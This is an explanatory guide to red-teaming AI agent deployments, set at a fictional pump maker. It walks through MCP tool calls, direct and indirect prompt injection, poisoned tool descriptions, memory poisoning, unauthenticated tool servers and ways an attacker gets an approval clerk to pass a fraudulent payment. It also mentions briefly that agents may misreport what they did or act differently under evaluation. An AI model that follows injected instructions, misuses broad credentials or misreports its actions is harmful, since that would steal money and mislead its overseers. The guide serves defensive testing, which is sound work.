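# Red-teaming AI agent deployments: misconfigured tool servers, malicious tools and deceived users

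## What is an AI agent deployment, and what does a red team test in it?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or prepare a bank transfer. An agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by sending an email or moving money, whereas a chatbot's mistakes stay on the screen until somebody acts on them. An agent deployment is the agent plus everything it needs in daily use, including the programs that run its tools, the accounts it acts under, and the people who give it work or approve what it proposes.

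A red team is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission, as a real adversary would, to show the owner what such an adversary could achieve. Companies have long hired red teams to test their networks, buildings and staff. An agent deployment adds a new kind of target, a model that acts on plain-language instructions and sometimes follows instructions from people it should not obey.

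### The parts of an agent

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They describe an agent as a language model with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. For a red team, it helps to divide the system slightly differently, into model, instructions, tools, memory, credentials and approval prompts.

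The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the host, reads that text and passes any request to use a tool to the tool server, the program that offers the tool. The host also assembles the model's input, called its context, from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the tools have returned so far. Memory is text that the host stores after one task and adds to the context of a later one. Credentials are the keys and tokens that make a mail system or a finance system accept the agent's requests. They determine what the agent can do, regardless of who is asking. An approval prompt is the dialog in which a person allows or refuses an action the agent proposes.

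Aldermoor, a fictional maker of industrial pumps, will serve as the example. Its purchasing department runs an agent that reads supplier mail, searches contracts and prepares payments, and a clerk approves each payment before it goes to the bank. The six agencies describe a worse case, in which an organisation has no such clerk. It gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An intruder compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. At Aldermoor, an attacker would have to get past the clerk as well as the agent's model.

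| Part | At Aldermoor | Who shapes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A commercial model, reached over the internet | The model's developer |
| Instructions | A page of purchasing rules, plus the task of the day | The IT department and the clerk |
| Mail tool server | Searches and reads the purchasing mailbox | Anyone who can send Aldermoor a mail |
| Contract tool server | Searches the contract archive | Purchasing staff, and suppliers whose documents sit in the archive |
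| Payments tool server | Prepares transfers in the finance system | The finance department |
| Currency tool server | Converts foreign prices | The outside developer who runs it |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers, such as their usual bank details | The agent, from what it has read |
| Credentials | One service account for mail, contracts and payments | The IT department |
| Approval prompt | Payee, account number, amount and a short reason | The agent fills it in, the clerk decides |

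Outsiders write much of what this agent reads, and it uses the same service account for everything from opening an email to preparing a transfer.

### One tool call from start to finish

Aldermoor's host connects to its tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly common.

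Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay a valve supplier's latest invoice. The maintainers walk through the messages of a call in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, and under the revision of 28 July 2026 the sequence goes like this:

1. **The host connects.** It creates one client, a small connecting component, for each tool server. Some servers run on the same machine as the host and others somewhere on the internet. Earlier revisions opened with a handshake that started a session. The July revision dropped both, so every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities with it. A client may first ask a server what it supports, but it can also skip the question.
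2. **The server lists its tools.** The client sends a request for the list, and the server returns, for each tool, a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects.
3. **The descriptions enter the model's context.** The host usually merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model. A tool description is therefore text from the server's author that the model reads before it has done any work.
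4. **The model chooses a call.** It writes out a tool's name and the inputs, here the payments tool with a payee, an account number and an amount.
5. **A person may approve it.** The host intercepts the model's request and, if its developer built it that way, shows the clerk an approval prompt.
6. **The server runs the tool.** The host routes the call to the right server, which does the work under the credentials it holds or receives.
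7. **The result returns to the context.** The host adds the server's answer to the conversation, and the model reads it before deciding what to do next.

Paying one invoice takes several such rounds. The agent has to find the email, look up the contract, perhaps convert a price, and then prepare the transfer. Each round adds more outside text to the model's input.

The fifth step is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, says that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call and that clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. SHOULD, unlike MUST, marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason. The general principles in the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) are stricter. They state that users must explicitly consent to all operations, and that developers should treat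 tools with the caution due to arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool may do anything its machine permits.

Under either wording, a tool server cannot check that a person reviewed the call. The call carries the tool's name, its inputs and some data about the client, but no standard field records a person's consent. A server can pause a call and request the user's confirmation. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, welcomed this option and gave the example of a query that would delete data. But the user's answer reaches the server through the host, so the server has to rely on the host to have shown the user the request.

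The list from the second step can also change later. If a server announces that its tools have changed, the host typically fetches the new list and passes it to the model, possibly in the middle of a conversation. The model may therefore be reading a different list from the one Aldermoor's IT department reviewed when it connected the currency server.

The Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for security boundaries. The host keeps the full conversation, isolates the servers from one another and controls what passes between them. These boundaries separate programs, but they don't separate texts once the host has placed them in the model's context, where the currency tool's description, a supplier's email and the clerk's request appear one after another.

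### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces prompt injection to this process. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the NCSC says that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

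Developers mark the operator's instructions, the user's request and a tool's output differently in the context, and train models to give them different weight. This makes a model less likely to act on a stray instruction in an email, but it is a learned tendency, and the markers are just more tokens. The Record reports that the NCSC sees such methods as adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in.

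In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a form field, and a vulnerable program pastes them into its own query. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. Nobody has found an equally firm separation between instructions and data inside a language model, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will.

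Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its writer had no authority to instruct the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. For example, in one of the six agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to apply a security patch to every device and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

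Indirect prompt injection arrives inside content the agent reads. The Record describes an NCSC example in which a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruitment system to approve it for interview. The attacker needs no account and never interacts with the system directly. At Aldermoor, the equivalent is an invoice with a passage written for the agent instead of the clerk. The clerk has made an ordinary request, sees nothing odd, and may never open the mail. Tool descriptions can also carry injected instructions. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that the model treats a tool's description as trusted context, which attackers exploit in tool poisoning by hiding instructions in the tool's description or schema.

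False data can deceive an agent without containing any instructions. An invoice with the wrong bank account, for example, fools an agent for the same reason it fools people. A filter that looks for commands in incoming mail would let the invoice through.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, the program that translated users' source code, also updated the billing file, so it had permission to write there. Users did not have that permission, but they could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. Lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy* describe what happens when a user names the billing file. The operating system checks the compiler's permissions, which allow the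 write, so the debugging output overwrites the billing records.

Every component in that story followed its rules. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and it used the system's authority to serve the user's request. A program is a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority induces the program to use it on their behalf. Aldermoor's agent can be one because it has the right to prepare payments, and suppliers, who don't have that right, can write to it. The six agencies use the same term for their procurement scenario.

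Hardy writes that the incident convinced him of the need for capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. If users had been required to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, none of them could have supplied one for the billing file. According to The Record, the NCSC holds that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes its description of them as an "inherently confusable deputy". This seems right about the model itself, because a capability belongs to a particular request, and a model that has read text from a dozen people in one context cannot reliably tell whose request an action serves. The argument is weaker for the software around the model. A payments server is ordinary code, and it can reject a transfer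 to an unknown account regardless of the model's output.

The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends planning for the worst case, because an injection into a model that can call tools could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. It says that no product removes the remaining risk, which has to be managed through design, build and operation, and that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor use for a language model. Aldermoor should therefore plan for an attacker who can read the purchasing mailbox, search the contracts and fill in transfers. Only the clerk can then block a fraudulent transfer, and a clerk who sees too many approval prompts may stop reading them.

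### Evaluation, penetration test and red-team exercise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluations, penetration tests and red-team exercises for agents, but they do not define the boundaries between them. Practitioners also use the terms loosely. For somebody commissioning the work, the important differences are what the testers attack and what counts as a finding.

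A **model evaluation** runs a model through prepared cases and counts the outcomes. A tester might plant instructions in several hundred mock supplier emails and report the share that the model obeys. Testers can use this rate to compare two models, or one model before and after a change. The six agencies warn that current methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently while under evaluation. If the test leaves out Aldermoor's service account and its clerk, testers also can't tell whether a rate of 2% means a harmless nuisance or a stolen payment every month.

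A **penetration test** looks for exploitable flaws in software and its configuration. At Aldermoor, the tester would look, for example, for a tool server that answers requests without authentication or one that runs its input as an operating system command. The tester can usually reproduce such a flaw on demand. But the payments server could pass this test with no findings and still prepare a transfer to a fraudster, because the agent would send it an authenticated, correctly formed request.

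A **red-team exercise** is an authorised simulation of an adversary pursuing a stated objective against a working system and its people. For Aldermoor, the objective might be to have the agent prepare, and the clerk approve, a payment to an account that the red team controls. The team might start with only the ability to send mail. It may combine a planted instruction, the over-broad service account and a plausible reason in the approval prompt, none of which would look alarming if reported separately. The agencies say that risks in agent systems often emerge from interactions between components, including humans, and that analysing one component at a time is insufficient.

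Yang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who are describing their own open-source testing tool, use "red teaming" for a wider range of work. They divide the attack surface into infrastructure, tools and protocol, agent behaviour, and model, and argue that each layer needs its own kind of evidence. Testers can establish an infrastructure flaw by matching a server's version against a list of known vulnerabilities, but they have to interact with a running agent to find out whether it will misuse a tool. To learn how often a model gives way to hostile prompts, they need statistics. The scheme is useful for checking that a test plan covers every layer, but all four layers are technical, so it leaves out people such as Aldermoor's clerk.

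A red-team exercise yields very few data points. If the payment goes through, Aldermoor knows that one route worked on one day with one clerk, but has learned little about how often it would work. If the team fails, another team with another idea might have succeeded. The owner of an important deployment will therefore probably want an evaluation and a penetration test as well. It may make sense to do these first, so that the red team does not spend its time on an unlocked server. The red team also works against a live finance process and tries to deceive a real employee, which the other tests mostly avoid, so Aldermoor and the team have to agree beforehand on what the team may touch and whom it may mislead.

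## How is a red-team exercise scoped to include AI agents?

The scope of a red-team exercise is the written agreement on what the team may attack, where it starts and what it tries to achieve. In a conventional exercise, the scope is mostly a list of systems. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, which covers simulated attacks on British financial firms, a firm and its regulator write down the important business services, the key systems that support them, and the damage the testers should attempt to confidentiality, integrity or availability. If Aldermoor did the same for its purchasing department, it would list the finance system, the mailbox and the contract archive, and probably the agent as one more application. The red team would then know that it may attack the agent, but not which parts an attacker could reach.

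### What a list of systems misses

Tool descriptions are the easiest part to overlook, because a developer can rewrite one without changing the tool server's version number. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on twelve months of red-team engagements, adds poisoned descriptions to its list of failures. Microsoft advises defenders to treat tool descriptions as code by pinning their versions and monitoring them for changes.

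An ordinary scope covers the accounts of staff and administrators, but may omit the agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a customer-support agent whose owner connects an outside scheduling component and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, can call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Testers whose scope named only the support agent would have to stop before reaching the billing and refund agents.

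Microsoft reports that one successful injection can plant an instruction in an agent's memory, and that the agent then carries the instruction into later sessions. At Aldermoor, the harm might appear in a payment run three weeks after the red team has finished. The scope therefore has to state whether the team may write to memory, how long it will watch for effects, and who will clean up.

The usual scope list covers approval prompts only in part. It includes the clerk as a possible phishing target and may include the prompt as a screen in some application, but the attacker needs both, along with the rule that decides when a prompt appears. This gap matters because bypassing human approval was the failure that Microsoft's red teamers exploited most consistently.

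Finally, the six agencies note that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, because the model's output is partly random and because its context and surroundings change. A tester therefore learns very little from a planted instruction that fails once. The scope should set how many attempts the team gets, and which model version, instructions and tool list Aldermoor will hold fixed during those attempts.

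### Listing the agents and choosing the harms

To scope a red-team exercise for an agent deployment, a team answers six questions: which agents, tools and permissions exist, which harms matter, where the attacker starts, what the attacker wants, where the test runs, and what evidence counts as success. The order matters because a team that begins with an interesting attack tends to end up with an objective that doesn't matter to the business.

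The inventory comes first because nobody can authorise a test of an agent they don't know about. Microsoft recommends a software bill of materials, a formal list of components, for every deployed agent. It should include plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions as well as code. The six agencies suggest keeping a registry of agents and comparing it regularly with the agents that are actually running. For scoping, names and versions are not enough. Aldermoor would want to answer these questions about each tool:

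- Who wrote the description, and who can change it without asking Aldermoor?
- Which credentials does the tool use, and what else do they open?
- Does it only read, or can it also write, send or pay?
- Can anybody undo its actions, and how quickly?
- Does an approval prompt appear first, and which program decides that?

The same questions apply to memory and to other systems that act on the agent's output. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to trust the procurement agent's actions, although nobody had designed it as an authority. The red team can also check the inventory just by asking the agent what tools it has. According to Microsoft, many of its highest-impact attack chains depended on details of the system's design, which its testers often got just by asking. If Aldermoor's agent mentions a tool that is missing from the inventory, the red team can report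 that as a finding before the exercise begins.

Next, the business chooses which harms the exercise will cover. The people who would bear the loss, here the heads of purchasing and finance, should decide, because the IT department is unlikely to know whether a leaked price list would hurt Aldermoor more than the theft of €20,000. A reasonable starting set is loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which for purchasing might mean leaked supplier prices, a payment to the wrong account, and a week without orders.

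In its original taxonomy, Microsoft separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. An agent that serves some users worse than others without being told to is an example of a safety failure. A red team with a background in network security may never consider whether Aldermoor's agent treats small suppliers unfairly. Leaving this out of the exercise is defensible, but it should be a deliberate decision.

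The discussion of harms may also end the exercise early. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Preparing payments hardly qualifies, so Aldermoor might reasonably remove the payments tool instead of paying a team to attack it. The rest of the example assumes it keeps the tool.

### Where the attacker starts

A starting position is the access the scope gives the attacker at the outset. Four starting positions cover most of what could happen to an agent like Aldermoor's.

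| Starting position | What the attacker controls | At Aldermoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside correspondent | Text that the agent will read | Anyone who can email the purchasing department |
| Tool publisher | A tool's description, code and results | The developer of the currency server |
| Ordinary employee | A normal login and a place on the office network | A warehouse worker with no access to contracts or payments |
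| Holder of a compromised server | A trusted server, its credentials and whatever the agent sends it | An intruder on the machine that runs the mail tool server |

All four attacker positions have a basis in the agencies' scenarios. The agencies describe phishing emails that carry instructions for an agent monitoring a mailbox. They also warn of "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one, and add that agents tend to favor tools with persuasive descriptions. The other two positions are the malicious insider and the compromised low-risk tool, both described earlier. The scenarios are illustrations and don't show how common each type of attacker is.

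There is some stronger evidence that tool publishers can be a threat. Microsoft cites the case of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents that appeared in January 2026. Investigators found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, some of which stole credentials while posing as trading bots. Aldermoor doesn't use OpenClaw, so the figure is of little use in estimating its own risk, but it shows that attackers will publish tools and wait for somebody to install them.

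The test depends on the attacker's position. An outside correspondent has to get a message past the mail filter, and the agent then has to open it. A tool publisher has neither problem, because the host loads the tool's description anyway. An attacker who controls a compromised server may not need to influence the model, since the server's credentials might be enough.

The scope should also settle what the attacker knows. A real intruder could study Aldermoor for months, whereas a red team may have a few weeks. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which covers simulated attacks on financial firms, therefore allows the firm to give testers information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical constraints. If the testers get stuck, the firm may also give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and log it. A leg-up must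 not hand over the objective or switch off a security control. Aldermoor could therefore place a blocked email directly in the mailbox, but it could not disable the approval prompt.

### Objective, environment and evidence

The objective should describe a business outcome, such as "Have the clerk approve a transfer to an account the red team has chosen." "Achieve prompt injection" is a worse objective because a team could meet it with a harmless result, such as making the agent answer in rhyme. Specifying the outcome also leaves the team free to choose its method, in keeping with the ECB's instruction that testers who meet an obstacle should look for another way to the goal.

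Threat-led tests call this sort of objective, tied to a particular system, a "flag". For an agent, it also seems worth setting intermediate flags. The agent reaches the first when it reads the attacker's text, and the second when it stores something false or calls a tool it had no reason to call. The final flag is the payment going through. A team that reaches only the second flag has still shown Aldermoor how far an attack sent by email can get toward making a payment.

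The six agencies recommend testing an agent's behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before the agent goes into production. But threat-led tests of banks run on live systems, because copies tend to lack the neglected accounts and hurried people that attackers rely on. A copy of an agent can also give misleading results if it has an empty memory, a newer model or fewer tools than the original.

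Aldermoor can have the team make its repeated attempts on a faithful copy, then try its best route on the live system, aiming at a canary. A canary is a harmless marked file, credential, account or server whose use proves that an attack reached it. Here it could be a bank account that Aldermoor owns. Ownership also affects the scope, because the currency server belongs to an outside developer and Aldermoor can't authorise an attack on somebody else's machine. The Bank of England reminds testers that they need permission for the systems in scope to comply with the Computer Misuse Act, the British law on hacking. Aldermoor can either get the developer's consent or let the red team run its own imitation of the server.

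Evidence that an attack succeeded has to come from outside the model, because an agent may report that it has paid an invoice when it has done nothing, or leave an unwanted action out of its summary. For a payment, the proof is an entry in the finance system that shows the canary account, together with the tool call that created it and a copy of the approval prompt as the clerk saw it. The scope should also specify in advance how to count a near miss, such as a transfer that the agent prepared and the clerk refused. Otherwise the red team will be inclined to count it as a successful attack and the IT department as a failed one. The team can calculate the share of attempts that succeed only if it logs every attempt, including the uninteresting ones.

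### What the published frameworks add

Several organisations publish lists of what can go wrong with agents, which a red team can use to find attacks it has overlooked. The lists count different things, so their numbers of categories aren't comparable.

Microsoft published its taxonomy in April 2025, after red-teaming its own agents and interviewing outside practitioners. As well as separating safety from security, it separates failures peculiar to agents from older ones that agents make worse, and it suggests that security staff use the entries to build chains of attack steps. Version 2.0 followed in June 2026 with seven new categories:

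1. **Supply-chain compromise** through plugins, tool servers and prompt templates.
2. **Goal hijacking**, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final aim.
3. **Escalation of trust between agents**, in which one agent claims a role or permission and another doesn't check.
4. **Visual attacks** on agents that operate a screen, for instance through text too small for a person to read.
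5. **Contamination of a session**, in which early data biases later steps although no single step looks wrong.
6. **Abuse of MCP and plugins**, including poisoned tool descriptions.
7. **Disclosure of capabilities**, such as tool names or the rules that trigger an approval prompt.

Microsoft gives mixed advice on how to use these. It tells red teamers to treat all seven as mandatory areas of coverage, but it also calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells readers to ask whether each failure can occur in their system. The second approach is more sensible, since Aldermoor has only one agent and therefore no trust between agents to test. The new version's main strength is that it draws on real engagements. However, Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving the number of engagements, so nobody outside the company can tell how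 well its experience applies to a pump maker.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a red-teaming guide for agents in May 2025. It lists twelve areas to test, including memory manipulation, supply-chain attacks and failures to alert a human supervisor. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its rankings of web vulnerabilities, published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. That list includes tool misuse, abuse of the agent's identity and exploitation of people's trust in it. OWASP also has a separate MCP Top 10 for tool servers and their connections, which includes exposed secrets and poisoned tools.

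MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, the American research organisation MITRE and eleven other organisations compiled in 2020. The six agencies recommend ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat modelling. For testing, they suggest varying the agent's autonomy, its tools and whether other agents are present; sampling several responses to the same prompt; and running simulations with several agents or with deliberately induced faults.

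| Framework | What it lists | Most useful for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft taxonomy, 2.0 | Ways an agent can fail | Checking that scenarios cover new kinds of failure |
| Cloud Security Alliance guide | Areas to test | Turning a risk into a test |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Leading risks for applications | Explaining priorities to developers and managers |
| OWASP MCP Top 10 | Risks in tool servers | Examining one server and its connections |
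| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Describing attack steps in shared terms |
| Six agencies | Risks and good practice | Varying the conditions of a test |

The lists overlap heavily on injected instructions, untrustworthy tools and excessive permissions, so one attack can count under several categories. If the currency server's description leads the agent to change a payee, then in Microsoft's taxonomy alone this is a supply-chain compromise, an abuse of MCP and probably goal hijacking. A team that counts categories could report wide coverage after testing a single attack. It seems better to choose one main list, mark each category as tested, inapplicable or left out, and give a reason for the last two. The team can then use the other lists to check for gaps.

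Scoping the exercise requires deciding whether Aldermoor should worry more about a leaked contract or a false payment, whether its currency developer is a plausible attacker, how many attempts are enough, whether the team may deceive a real clerk, and when to stop. These decisions depend on the business, so no list can settle them, and a tester who fills in a matrix of attacks without them has not defined the scope.

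### How banks scope threat-led tests

Financial regulators have a more developed procedure for making such decisions. A threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise in which testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires these tests of certain financial firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The rules apply mainly to systemically important institutions and to payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year. The European Commission modelled them on the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, so the two procedures are largely the same.

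The firm starts from its critical or important functions, roughly those whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. It lists all of them and explains why each is in or out of the test. For each function included, it names the supporting systems and any outside provider, and sets a preliminary flag for each system. The firm's management body approves the scoping document. The ECB considers about ten functions a reasonable maximum for one test.

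An outside threat-intelligence provider then studies who might attack the firm and what they could find out about it, and proposes scenarios. The firm selects at least three. The Commission wants the provider's report to include separate scenarios that compromise availability, integrity and confidentiality. At most one of the selected scenarios may be based on a forward-looking, even fictional, threat instead of a known one. The ECB calls this "scenario-X". The testers write a plan that states which techniques are permitted and forbidden. The active phase lasts at least twelve weeks.

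CBEST, the British scheme, gives the regulator a larger role at the start. The Bank of England has the regulator identify the important business services. The firm then proposes the systems, and the firm and the regulator agree on the damage to attempt. *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, published in June 2026 by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, compares four schemes from outside the EU with TIBER-EU to help firms judge testers' past experience. It places CBEST and Canada's scheme closer to TIBER-EU than those of Hong Kong and Singapore, where supervisors play a smaller part.

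An agent fits into this procedure fairly easily. It will rarely be a critical function, but it may support one. If a bank's agent prepares payments, then payments are the function, the agent is a supporting system, and an altered transfer is a flag on integrity. Testers may also use an agent that nobody listed, such as one that summarises mail for the payments team, because the ECB lets them use a firm's entire IT infrastructure as an entry point or stepping stone.

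It is less obvious whether an agent scenario counts as threat-led. A threat intelligence provider may find few documented attacks on agents in banking, which would push the scenario into the single scenario-X slot. But the attacker can be conventional even if the route is new. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which reviews thirteen assessments, finds that the most frequent scenarios involved compromised suppliers, social engineering and malicious insiders. In an agent scenario, these correspond well to a tool publisher, an outside correspondent and an ordinary employee. Testers also exploited poorly restricted service accounts, a weakness that many agents could inherit. The Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* adds a reason to give an attacker inside access from the start, since this tests controls within the network, where defences may be thinner.

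The Commission's regulation never mentions AI, and neither TIBER-EU's chapters on scoping and scenarios nor CBEST's section on scoping names AI agents. Their references to people, processes and technologies are broad enough to include agents, however. The CBEST review discusses AI as a source of exposure and as an aid to attackers who write phishing mail. On 2 September 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British finance, published further material on AI and cyber resilience. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the FCA's review as a study of how firms use, test and prepare for models with cyber capabilities, which is a different question from how to attack a firm's own agents. A bank planning an agent scenario should ask its supervisor whether newer guidance applies.

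The bank procedure is a good way to choose scenarios, but its tests are too infrequent for agents, which can change quickly. The ECB regards an interval of three years as normal because the exercises are expensive. Aldermoor's currency developer can change a tool description at any time.

### A scope sheet for Aldermoor

Aldermoor can borrow the practices of starting from functions, setting flags and explaining omissions. It can skip the twelve weeks because it is not a bank and no regulator will read its scope. Its scope sheet has one scenario for each of the three attack routes. The numbers of attempts are illustrative.

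| | 1. Misconfigured tool server | 2. Malicious tool | 3. Deceived user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Target** | Contract tool server | Currency tool server and the agent's memory | Agent, approval prompt and clerk |
| **Attacker starts as** | Warehouse employee on the office network | Publisher of the currency tool | Outside correspondent |
| **Harm** | Leaked supplier prices | False bank details that persist | Payment to a fraudster |
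| **Objective** | Read a marked contract without permission | Have the agent store the canary account as a supplier's own | Have the clerk approve a transfer to the canary account |
| **Environment** | Live server, marked contract only | Isolated copy, with a currency server run by the red team | Live mailbox, agent and clerk |
| **Attempts** | Five working days | Twenty fresh sessions | Three emails over four weeks |
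| **Possible leg-up** | The server's network address | Names of the agent's other tools | Delivery of an email that the filter blocked |
| **Evidence of success** | Server log shows the marked contract leaving for the employee's machine | Memory holds the account number, and a later session proposes paying it | Finance system shows the approved transfer, with a saved copy of the prompt |

The first scenario can succeed without a mistake by the model, because the employee may be able to query the contract server directly. One success is therefore enough to show the problem exists, and repeated trials would add little. The second scenario depends on the model's behaviour, so it gets twenty sessions, each starting from the same clean copy of memory. It also needs a follow-up session, because a false number stored in memory does no harm until it is used.

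The third could fail because the agent ignores the email, the payments server rejects the account, or the clerk refuses. Aldermoor would learn something different about its defences from each failure, so the team saves the record of every stage even when no money moves.

The sheet also excludes scenarios in which an intruder already controls the mail tool server, because Aldermoor expects to learn more from the easier starting positions first. It excludes attacks on availability too, since the purchasing department can place orders by telephone for a week. Of Microsoft's seven new categories, trust between agents doesn't apply. Visual attacks apply only loosely, because the agent reads scanned invoices but doesn't operate a screen. The team therefore puts the text of one of its three emails inside an image.

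The last entry on the sheet covers changes during the exercise. Under the Commission's rules, the head of the firm's control team and the authority's test managers must approve any later change to the test plan. Aldermoor needs a similar rule for changes it doesn't make itself. If the model's developer releases an update in the second week, the IT department either keeps the old version until the red team has finished or records the date of the update, so that nobody counts attempts against the two versions together.

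## How do misconfigured tool servers let attackers in?

In the first scenario on Aldermoor's scope sheet, a warehouse employee tries to read a marked contract, possibly without involving the agent. If the contract tool server accepts requests from anyone who connects, the employee can use a short program on a laptop to send it the same search request the host would send. No approval prompt appears, because the program bypasses the host.

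A tool server has the same faults as ordinary software, so an honest operator can let attackers in by getting the code or the settings wrong. These faults do more damage in a tool server because it tends to hold credentials for something valuable, such as a mailbox or a finance system. An intruder usually has to work out what an unfamiliar web service does, but a tool server provides a list of its tools on request. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the protocol does not require a login for this request.

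### Servers that answer anyone

Many tool servers lack authentication, a check on who is calling, partly because of how MCP began. When a server runs on the user's own machine, the host can start it and exchange text with it directly, an arrangement called stdio. A stdio server hardly needs a login, since only the program that started it can talk to it. The missing login becomes a problem when a developer puts the same tools on a web host so that colleagues can use them. Padilla notes that popular hosting platforms issue a public address and leave authentication to the developer.

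*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that connected its customer-management system to a tool server for internal use and forgot to require a login. Anyone who found the server could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported the flaw and obtained a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Some tools also run operating system commands by design, and on a server with such tools, a missing login gives a stranger control of the machine.

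A tester connects without credentials, requests the tool list and then calls a harmless read-only tool. The tester needs both steps because a server may show its list to everyone and still check the caller before running anything. The tester then repeats the call with an expired token, an empty token and another employee's token. Padilla found servers whose fixed tokens were empty or predictable, so their login gave no real protection.

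A tool server meant for one machine may also be reachable from others. It can be set to accept connections from its own machine only, or from every network the machine belongs to. Developers sometimes choose the wider setting so a colleague's laptop can connect, then forget about it. Even with the narrower setting, a hostile web page can make the user's browser send a request to the server, because both run on the same machine. Browsers usually stop the page from reading the reply, but that doesn't help if the request itself starts a command.

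MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers, had a flaw of this kind in 2025, listed as CVE-2025-49596. The Inspector can launch programs on the developer's machine, and it did not check who sent the request. Hadrian, a security company, calls the flaw a backdoor, which suggests that somebody planted it, but gives missing authentication as the cause. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports a similar problem in kubectl-mcp-server, a tool server for managing computer clusters. An attacker can run code on the user's machine if the user interacts with a specially made web page.

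At Aldermoor, a tester would try to reach each local server from a second computer on the office network. They would also open a harmless test page in the company's standard browser and check whether a local server acts on the page's request.

### Credentials that open too much

The contract server only needs to read the archive, but if it holds the credentials for the service account that Aldermoor's agent uses for everything, an intruder who takes over the server can also prepare transfers. Companies use a single account for every tool because it is quick to set up, while with separate accounts someone has to decide what access each tool needs.

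A shared credential is a security risk even when nobody steals it. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* warns about servers that hold their own credential and have no role-based access control, the rules that give different users different rights. Such a server is a confused deputy, even with no language model involved, because it uses its own rights for every caller. A warehouse employee, for example, gets the same search results as the head of purchasing.

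A tester can check for this by having two employees with different rights run the same search and comparing the results. The tester also finds out what else each credential gives access to. In Aldermoor's first scenario, the team may report that the service account can prepare payments, but the team should not prepare one, because the scope only allows it to read the marked contract.

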